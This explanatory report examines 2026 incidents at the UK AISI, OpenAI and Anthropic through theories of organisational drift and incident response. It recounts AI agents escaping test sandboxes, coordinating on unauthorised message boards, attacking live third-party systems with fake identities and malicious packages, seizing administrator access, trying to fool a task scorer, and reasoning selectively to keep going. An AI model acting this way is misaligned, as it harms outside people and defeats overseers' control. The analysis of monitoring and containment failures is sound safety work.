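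A record of 300 harmless runs rules out only harm rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. If the company then expanded to 1,000 runs a day, it could have up to about ten harmful runs daily. It would need about 3,000 harmless runs to lower the limit to 0.1%.

These calculations also hold only if all the runs came from the same set-up. If the company changed something after every 30 runs, only the last 30 tested the current agent, and they are compatible with a harm rate of up to 9.5%. Replacing the model causes the same problem, because the old model's good record may be weak evidence about the new one.

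### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models, including their ability to attack computer networks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models in 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data, according to OpenAI (2026), which made one of the models. Their instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits.

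AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests, and AISI describes them as common practice in the field. Nobody told the agents what they could and could not do online. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave acceptably needed such instructions.

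Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all of them in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, in what Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts as nine of its runs:

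| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs, but if they all had the same rate, it could still be as high as 6.6%. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Several other models attacked as well, so the problem was not limited to Mythos 5.

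Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that their instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with the flawed instructions. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks may push models towards solutions that break the rules. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

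On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the source of traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day.

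The problem was detected late, though the response was fast. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. No one had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. A stranger who was suspicious of the code and the maintainer who rejected it did more to prevent harm than any of AISI's own controls.

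### Whether the institute drifted

AISI's explanation sounds like drift. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In most drift accounts, people gradually relax their precautions, but AISI has not described doing so. It kept the same settings while the models became more capable, so in Rasmussen's terms the accident boundary moved towards the work.

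There is good evidence that models' cyber capabilities were already growing quickly before the July incident. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and its researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, said that two newer models had since beaten that trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described one of them, a relative of the model in the July incident, as a step up over earlier models.

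The time horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A risk judgement made in November that seemed safe for a year could therefore have needed review by the summer. Risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as the time horizon, but AISI knew that the models it was testing were very different from those for which it had accepted the risk.

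It is less clear whether this was normalization of deviance. The Challenger engineers Vaughan studied had seen damaged O-rings and explained them away. AISI has not reported treating any earlier overstepping by agents as normal. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. The case would look more like Challenger if staff had noticed minor oversteps and dismissed them. If they had not, an assumption based on older models probably stayed in place after the models changed.

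Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. Hindsight may have influenced his view, but both facts were known beforehand. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had a suitable precaution available. OpenAI had also disclosed a comparable incident on July 21, although that left only four days to rethink a test programme.

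The original decision to allow internet access was probably reasonable, but failing to review it was less so. That failure is hard to attribute to anyone, because the tests of fault apply to a person's decision, and perhaps no one decided in 2026 to keep accepting the risk. Unless one person had a duty to review the original decision, everyone could continue with an arrangement that someone else had approved.

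AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of the paused evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This returns the burden of proof to the people who want to take the risk, a safeguard NASA had lost before the Challenger disaster.

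### Four mechanisms that may carry over to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing AI are prone to the same kind of drift. They compare Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Boeing modified an old aircraft because designing a new one would have been slower and more expensive. In AI, competition between companies and between the United States and China can make safety tests unwelcome when they delay a release.

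People also take false assurance from past success. An AI company may treat a model's uneventful release as evidence that its tests work, then rely on the same tests for a more capable model. The company is then wrongly counting harmless runs of an earlier set-up as evidence that the new one is safe.

Structural secrecy occurs when the ordinary division of work keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. For example, safety researchers at an AI company may know of a problem that the executives deciding on a release never hear about.

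Finally, independent oversight weakens. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI developers likewise write, apply and enforce many of their own safety policies, and outside bodies often lack the expertise to check them.

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to an agent whose permissions grow. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in rare situations. During development, engineers gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. In the two crashes that followed, the sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

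These mechanisms only partly explain what happened at AISI. It doesn't sell models, so commercial pressure explains little, though its wish to test models under realistic conditions may have had a similar effect. False assurance explains more, because AISI applied a judgement about earlier models to newer ones. AISI is also one of the few outside bodies with the expertise to check developers' work, yet its own safeguards fell behind, so independence from developers does not protect an organisation from drift. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the field's practices for managing risk.

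Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers openly, more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The comparison also blurs the different pressures that companies and states face.

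Another problem is that all three cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose them because investigators had documented them so well. Such cases can show how drift leads to an accident, but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. This suggests that drift is widespread, but it also means that many organisations must drift without a catastrophe, so drift is a poor predictor of one.

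### Finding drift after any accident

Any organisation makes many small changes, and after an accident an investigator can pick out the ones that led towards it. Suppose a company makes 40 changes in a year, each equally likely to raise or lower the risk by a small amount. The risk stays the same on average. Yet the chance that at least ten changes raised it is more than 99.9%, so an investigator will almost certainly be able to tell a convincing story about ten small steps towards disaster. The investigator would pay much less attention to the changes that lowered the risk.

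Vaughan's account partly answers this objection because she relied heavily on documents from before Challenger's launch, including the restriction, the waivers and the records of damaged O-rings. In the AISI case, the estimates of rising capability also date from before the incident, but the statement that AISI should have reviewed its judgement sooner came afterwards. AISI hasn't published the date when it first accepted the risk.

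Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for drift exists only after a failure, and that what they see in AI companies could also be organisations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by looking at what prompts changes to safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive. Researchers can test this on published policies without waiting for an accident. But a rival's new model often brings both competition and new information about risk, so the timing of a revision will not always show which explanation is right.

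### Signs that can be measured beforehand

The objection is much weaker if a company chooses its measures and sets its limits before anything goes wrong. Many companies could already keep the records needed for three measures.

A company can track shrinking safety margins by the age of its risk acceptances, which are decisions to go ahead despite a known danger. Each acceptance should record its date, the model it covered and why the risk seemed tolerable. The company can then count how many have passed a set age or cover a model no longer in use. The age limit should be shorter where models are improving quickly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Any acceptance that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's limits would have been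 out of date within months. A busy manager can renew an acceptance without reading it, so the company should also record how often a review changes anything.

A company can measure the share of an agent's permissions that go unused. If an agent has 20 permissions and has used 8 of them in the past 90 days, 60% are unused. Removing the other 12 reduces the number of possible pairs and triples of permissions from 1,330 to 84, which makes them far easier to review. At PocketOS, such a check might have shown that a token Crane needed only for web addresses could also delete data. Some rarely used permissions are worth keeping, such as the ability to restore a backup. The measure also depends on how finely the company divides permissions. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, so "internet access" would have counted as used. A list of the sites they needed would have shown how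 much of that access was unnecessary.

One measure is **the share of the agent's actions approved automatically**. If it rises from 60% to 90% in a year, the share that people review falls from 40% to 10%. The rise may be sensible if most of the new actions are harmless, so the company should count irreversible actions separately. It should also count approvals that a person gives within a second or two, which is too little time to consider an action properly. The automatic share is the easiest of the measures to disguise, because adding a prompt that everyone clicks through lowers the official figure without adding scrutiny.

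In AISI's case, the agents were supposed to work without help, so the share of automatic actions would probably have stayed close to 100% and shown no trend. The age of the risk acceptance would have been the most useful warning, though that judgment is made in hindsight. A fairer test would record all three measures across many deployments, including those that never fail, and check whether the deployments that later cause harm had worse figures beforehand.

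## How warnings are handled one by one and their meaning is lost

People in an organisation can notice every warning sign and still not understand what the signs mean together. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents and disasters in Britain and found that trouble had usually built up long beforehand. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called this build-up the incubation period. During this period, events contradict what people believe about the danger, but people overlook them, misread them or explain them away.

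Turner gave several reasons. Information is scattered among departments, people assume that someone else is dealing with a problem, and nobody likes to predict the worst. Dealing with a clear hazard can also distract people from a vaguer one. In 1966, a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. Earlier complaints had focused on the wet, fine waste that the colliery was tipping onto the heap, which drew attention away from the chance that the whole heap would slide.

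Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" when a division of labour scatters information like this, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists know the details, their managers read summaries, and doubts are left out as reports move up. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger did not know about the engineers' objections.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a group of agents has found a lasting way out of its test environment. Four odd events then occur, each five times as likely if the agents have escaped as if they have not. Someone who sees one of these events should put the chance of an escape at about 0.5%, but if the events are otherwise unrelated, seeing all four should raise it to about 38%. Four people who each see one event could all reasonably carry on, although anyone who saw all four would probably stop the test.

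### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

In 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents had no internet access but could install software from Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could reach the internet. Many also shared one credential for Artifactory. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says these controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

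On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how serious the team thought the activity was, or whether the team told anyone.

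Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on June 11 OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model with access to Artifactory and the messages earlier agents had left. This model later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If the May sighting had led someone to clear the message board and cut off Artifactory's internet connection, the new model would have had fewer chances to learn from either. It might still have managed without them, since agents rebuilt the board in only a day or two in July.

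The alert about port scanning came on June 27. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software. They also found the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing this until July 5.

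Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended that control about a week earlier. It would have helped much more if someone had also asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating. Otherwise, OpenAI might have repaired the store and restarted the tests, as it did in July.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy activity crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence that the agents had taken over Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and approved a restart of the tests on July 7.

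The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, reports that the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the board. Yet on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This is an example of structural secrecy. The summary mentions the May sighting but omits the June 27 alert, which appears only in the longer report.

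The software flaw was also a good decoy in Turner's sense, because it had a known repair and the responders could check that the repair worked. The cooperation between agents had no obvious repair, and it wasn't clearly the responsibility of the security team, the researchers who trained the model or the staff who ran the tests.

OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until someone understood that cooperation, or restarted them with chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what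 it learned from the incident.

### The intrusion and the delay in recognising it

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. Over the next five days, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed online.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and an account at another company that OpenAI has not named. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products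 were unaffected.

Hugging Face published that disclosure on July 16. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, apparently built on software for security research, but did not know which model the agents used. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in Artifactory, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue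 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had taken a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had searched its own records on July 17 for a connection, it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. But agents were still attacking OpenAI, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An earlier search might have prevented this.

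It seems obvious now that a company testing groups of hacking agents should have suspected them, but Hugging Face also assumed that a hostile outsider was responsible. It speculated that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI's staff also believed they had fixed their own problem ten days earlier.

### How many agents took part

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The persistent research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for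 the rest.

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board, but about 58% of those that did joined the attack. On July 11, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active board users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and most were not looking for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

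These figures are somewhat uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. They found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. Their review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so almost everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

Several researchers told the reviewers that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. This could mean that many people at OpenAI knew about the boards at the time, or that they learned about them from the later investigation.

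### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

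Agents rarely gave up on these tasks. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to look for ways around the sandbox and join the message board. Their training had probably encouraged this. When a tool was missing or broken in training, agents sometimes completed the task by breaking into part of their environment, and training rewarded them for the result. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the runs that produced the research model.

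Agents also weakened each other's restraint through their messages. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code at Hugging Face would go beyond its instructions, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The attack on Hugging Face may have been the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", as OpenAI describes it, but much the same conditions had occurred together in May. Agents had received tasks they could not complete, kept trying, left messages for one another and reached the internet. A company that knew all this would have had good reason to expect something similar from a more persistent model.

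OpenAI also accepts that its safeguards were at fault. Like AISI, it had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The agents lacked the standard instructions and software that OpenAI gives its commercial products. In later experiments, those instructions and software reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task more than 100-fold. This suggests that the deployment contributed as much as the model did, although OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

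### The three tests of fault

The published evidence supports only tentative answers:

| Decision | Did anyone break a rule? | Was it unreasonable on what they knew? | Was it enough to cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues after the May sighting | Unknown | Depends on whether the team reported it, and to whom | No |
| On-call staff let the test continue on June 27 | No known breach | Arguable | No |
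| OpenAI restarts the tests on July 7 | No known breach | Probably | No |

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the incident, but it is only now adding a procedure for models that act against their developers' intentions, and it is still writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate. Probably no rule required the May team to report what it saw or specified when the on-call staff should stop a test, so checking whether anyone broke a rule does little to show whether anyone erred.

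The on-call staff have a reasonable defence, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software and an agent that scans a network may appear to be doing its job. But the responders had also found a message board shared by agents that were supposed to be isolated, and nothing in the test called for one. Whether they should have stopped the run depends on facts OpenAI has not published, such as whether they knew about the internet access in May, how many similar alerts they dealt with each week and whether they had the authority to stop a test.

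The restart is harder to defend. The people who approved it did not need to know about the message board to see the danger, because agents had just taken over a system that was supposed to help contain them. Keeping the tests paused for another week, or turning on monitors the company already used elsewhere, would have been a small burden compared with the likely harm from another escape. In their favour, the responders had closed every route they knew about, and the agents needed new flaws to get out again.

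None of these decisions was enough on its own. If the May team and the on-call responders had made sure the leaders knew about the board, the leaders might well have restarted the tests with more precautions. If the leaders had kept the tests paused, the earlier silence would have done less harm.

### Whether the warnings were plain at the time

Several security specialists think that OpenAI had all the information it needed. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch further attacks. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, also quoted there, sees many failures, as well as a lack of controls that could have prevented the incident.

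In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau blames the design. He argues that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared service with a network connection. He notes that engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for over 30 years and now design them assuming that something will eventually get out. This criticism depends very little on hindsight, because the principle was well established before anyone built the test.

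*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack of this kind. This makes weak containment harder to excuse, but it does not mean that the staff on duty should have recognised a particular alert as the start of an attack.

The opposing view is that the signals became meaningful only once people could see them together. Seen alone, an agent's note about a missing file looks like a curiosity, a network scan during a hacking test looks routine, and an overloaded server looks like an engineering problem. OpenAI argues that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A timeline of the events also leaves out the thousands of unrelated alerts and odd transcripts that surrounded them.

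OpenAI's own position is ambiguous. In its technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Only the summary comes close to admitting that staff ought to have acted.

It is fairly reasonable to defend the on-call staff on June 27 by saying that the problem was clear only in hindsight, because their alert was ambiguous. That defence is weaker for the team in May, which had directly seen agents on the internet without permission. By July 5, OpenAI had proof that agents had seized control of part of its infrastructure, which was clearly serious even without knowing about Hugging Face.

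### Changes to incident response

OpenAI now plans to handle such incidents through one central process. It is defining severity levels, including for agents that try to get past a boundary or coordinate without permission, and specifying which teams must respond at each level. It is also deciding who has the authority to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. With this last change in place in July, an approver with a clear duty to ask about earlier incidents might have learned about the message board.

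OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

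The new 30-minute rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The responders had confirmed that the agents were doing something unintended but decided that it was tolerable. Because the alert was not a false alarm, the rule would have required them to pause the test, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough. But if most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, staff may learn to dismiss them within half an hour, much as users of coding agents learn to approve every prompt.

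A central process also has to receive the information. People noticed the odd behaviour in May without an automated alert, and OpenAI has not explained where the information went next. Its plan covers both software alerts and unusual behaviour that employees notice, but the second part will work only if a researcher who sees an agent leaving notes for other agents thinks it is worth reporting.

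## Wrong assumptions between organisations, and the model's own part in the harm

At OpenAI, teams in the same company failed to combine their information. When a deployment involves two companies, a safeguard can also be missing because each company believes the other has provided it. Each may check less because it expects the other to check, like reviewers who know that colleagues will check the same request. If two companies independently check 90% of test environments for an open internet connection, both will miss an open one 1% of the time. If each checks only half because it trusts the other to be careful, that figure rises to 25%.

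A misunderstanding between organisations contributed to four incidents in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test setup, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

### Four tests with an open connection

The test environments came from Irregular, a security company. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without the usual filters against hacking.

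Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which it had found by searching more of its stored transcripts.

| Model | What the agent did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then took administrator control of an outsider's machine | The machine's owner and one person whose details it read |
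| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company and its users, whose records it downloaded and altered |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the environment shut it down, then attacked neighbouring systems | A company whose application it broke into |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | The owners of 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company whose database it entered |

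Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 case the most harmful, because the agent reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, but it is more worried by what Mythos 5 did. To open an account on PyPI, that agent spent hundreds of steps looking for a usable e-mail address and phone number, and tried to get money for the phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the 15 systems that installed it probably belonged to security companies that check new packages. The amount of harm therefore depended partly on whose systems the agents happened to reach.

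The Opus 4.6 agent tried to end its task eight times but couldn't because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. At least one of the operational failures was therefore Anthropic's alone.

### What each company assumed

Anthropic assumed that the environments were sealed and told the models so as a fact. Irregular's assumptions are less clear. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" between the companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. It now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the simpler explanation that the isolation controls had not been configured (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*,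 2026).

Who was at fault depends on which of these explanations is correct. If Irregular's staff thought that Anthropic wanted internet access, both companies may have acted on sincere but incompatible beliefs. If the staff forgot to configure the controls, Irregular made an ordinary mistake and Anthropic failed to catch it. The public accounts do not show which happened.

Irregular also believed that the fictional company in the Opus 4.7 test did not exist. It usually checks invented names against real companies and websites, but it missed this one. Irregular mentions human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and that new websites can appear after someone has designed a test. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are three different causes and that Irregular does not say which one applied.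 The cause matters because one of Irregular's remedies, checking names again before each test, would directly address only the third.

Before starting, either company could have tried to reach a public website from the test machines. They would have had to check every machine, because the research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would have been much less reliable. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so someone who read 100 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong.

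No public account identifies a rule that either company broke. Both probably failed the test of reasonableness, because checking the connection would have been a small burden compared with the harm from a hacking agent on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Neither company's omission was enough to cause the harm on its own, since a proper check by the other would have found the open connection.

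Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that each environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

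### One supplier and four developers

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached real systems during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cases at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it had told them in late July. Calcalist reported that Meta learned of its case only when Irregular notified it. Google's case became public last, in September. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August Irregular declined to say whether any other customers were affected.

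Constantin argues that if four developers had lost control of four models, the lesson would be about what the models can do, but one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. This is a good example of common-cause failure. Four competing companies made the same mistake at once because they all relied on the same supplier to keep its environments sealed.

Irregular goes further, arguing that the problem came from a single test scenario and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Several models can get out through the same open connection and then act differently.

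### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model behaves in ways its developers did not want. Anthropic said the models had arguably been reasonable to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise, because it had told them they were offline and asked them to attack something.

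The July report already contained some of the evidence against this. Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that its target was a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

By August 31, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems. In September it called the alignment problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task). It also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because its only evidence was what the models said they believed. Crane had relied on the same kind of evidence when he treated the PocketOS agent's confession as an explanation of the deletion.

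In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120. But if the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

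### What the edited transcripts show

These replays are called resampling experiments. Investigators cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue many times. The model and the earlier steps stay the same, so a consistent difference in what happens next is good evidence that the change caused it.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
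| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | No clear change: about 45% continued towards publishing the package either way |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host is live on the public internet | None continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems are in scope | 90% stopped at once, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
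| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | All stopped within four turns of finding their target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | 67% still engaged with the real site, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% engaged with it, mostly by reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator forbidding access | None engaged with it |

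The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger evidence raised that share to about 88%, yet the model continued about as often. Since correcting much of the mistake made so little difference, a sincere mistake about the environment can't be the whole explanation.

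Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and asked directly whether each looked real. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly, but it does show that the model could recognise the evidence.

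The behaviour of the other two models supports the operational explanation more strongly. Opus 4.7 usually identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted, and a clear prohibition stopped it. The research model gave up once it had a way to do so. A list of permitted systems and a working way to give up might have prevented two of the incidents, even with the connection open. But the reminder's effect on Mythos 5 faded quickly, so a line at the start of a run of over a thousand actions may not be enough.

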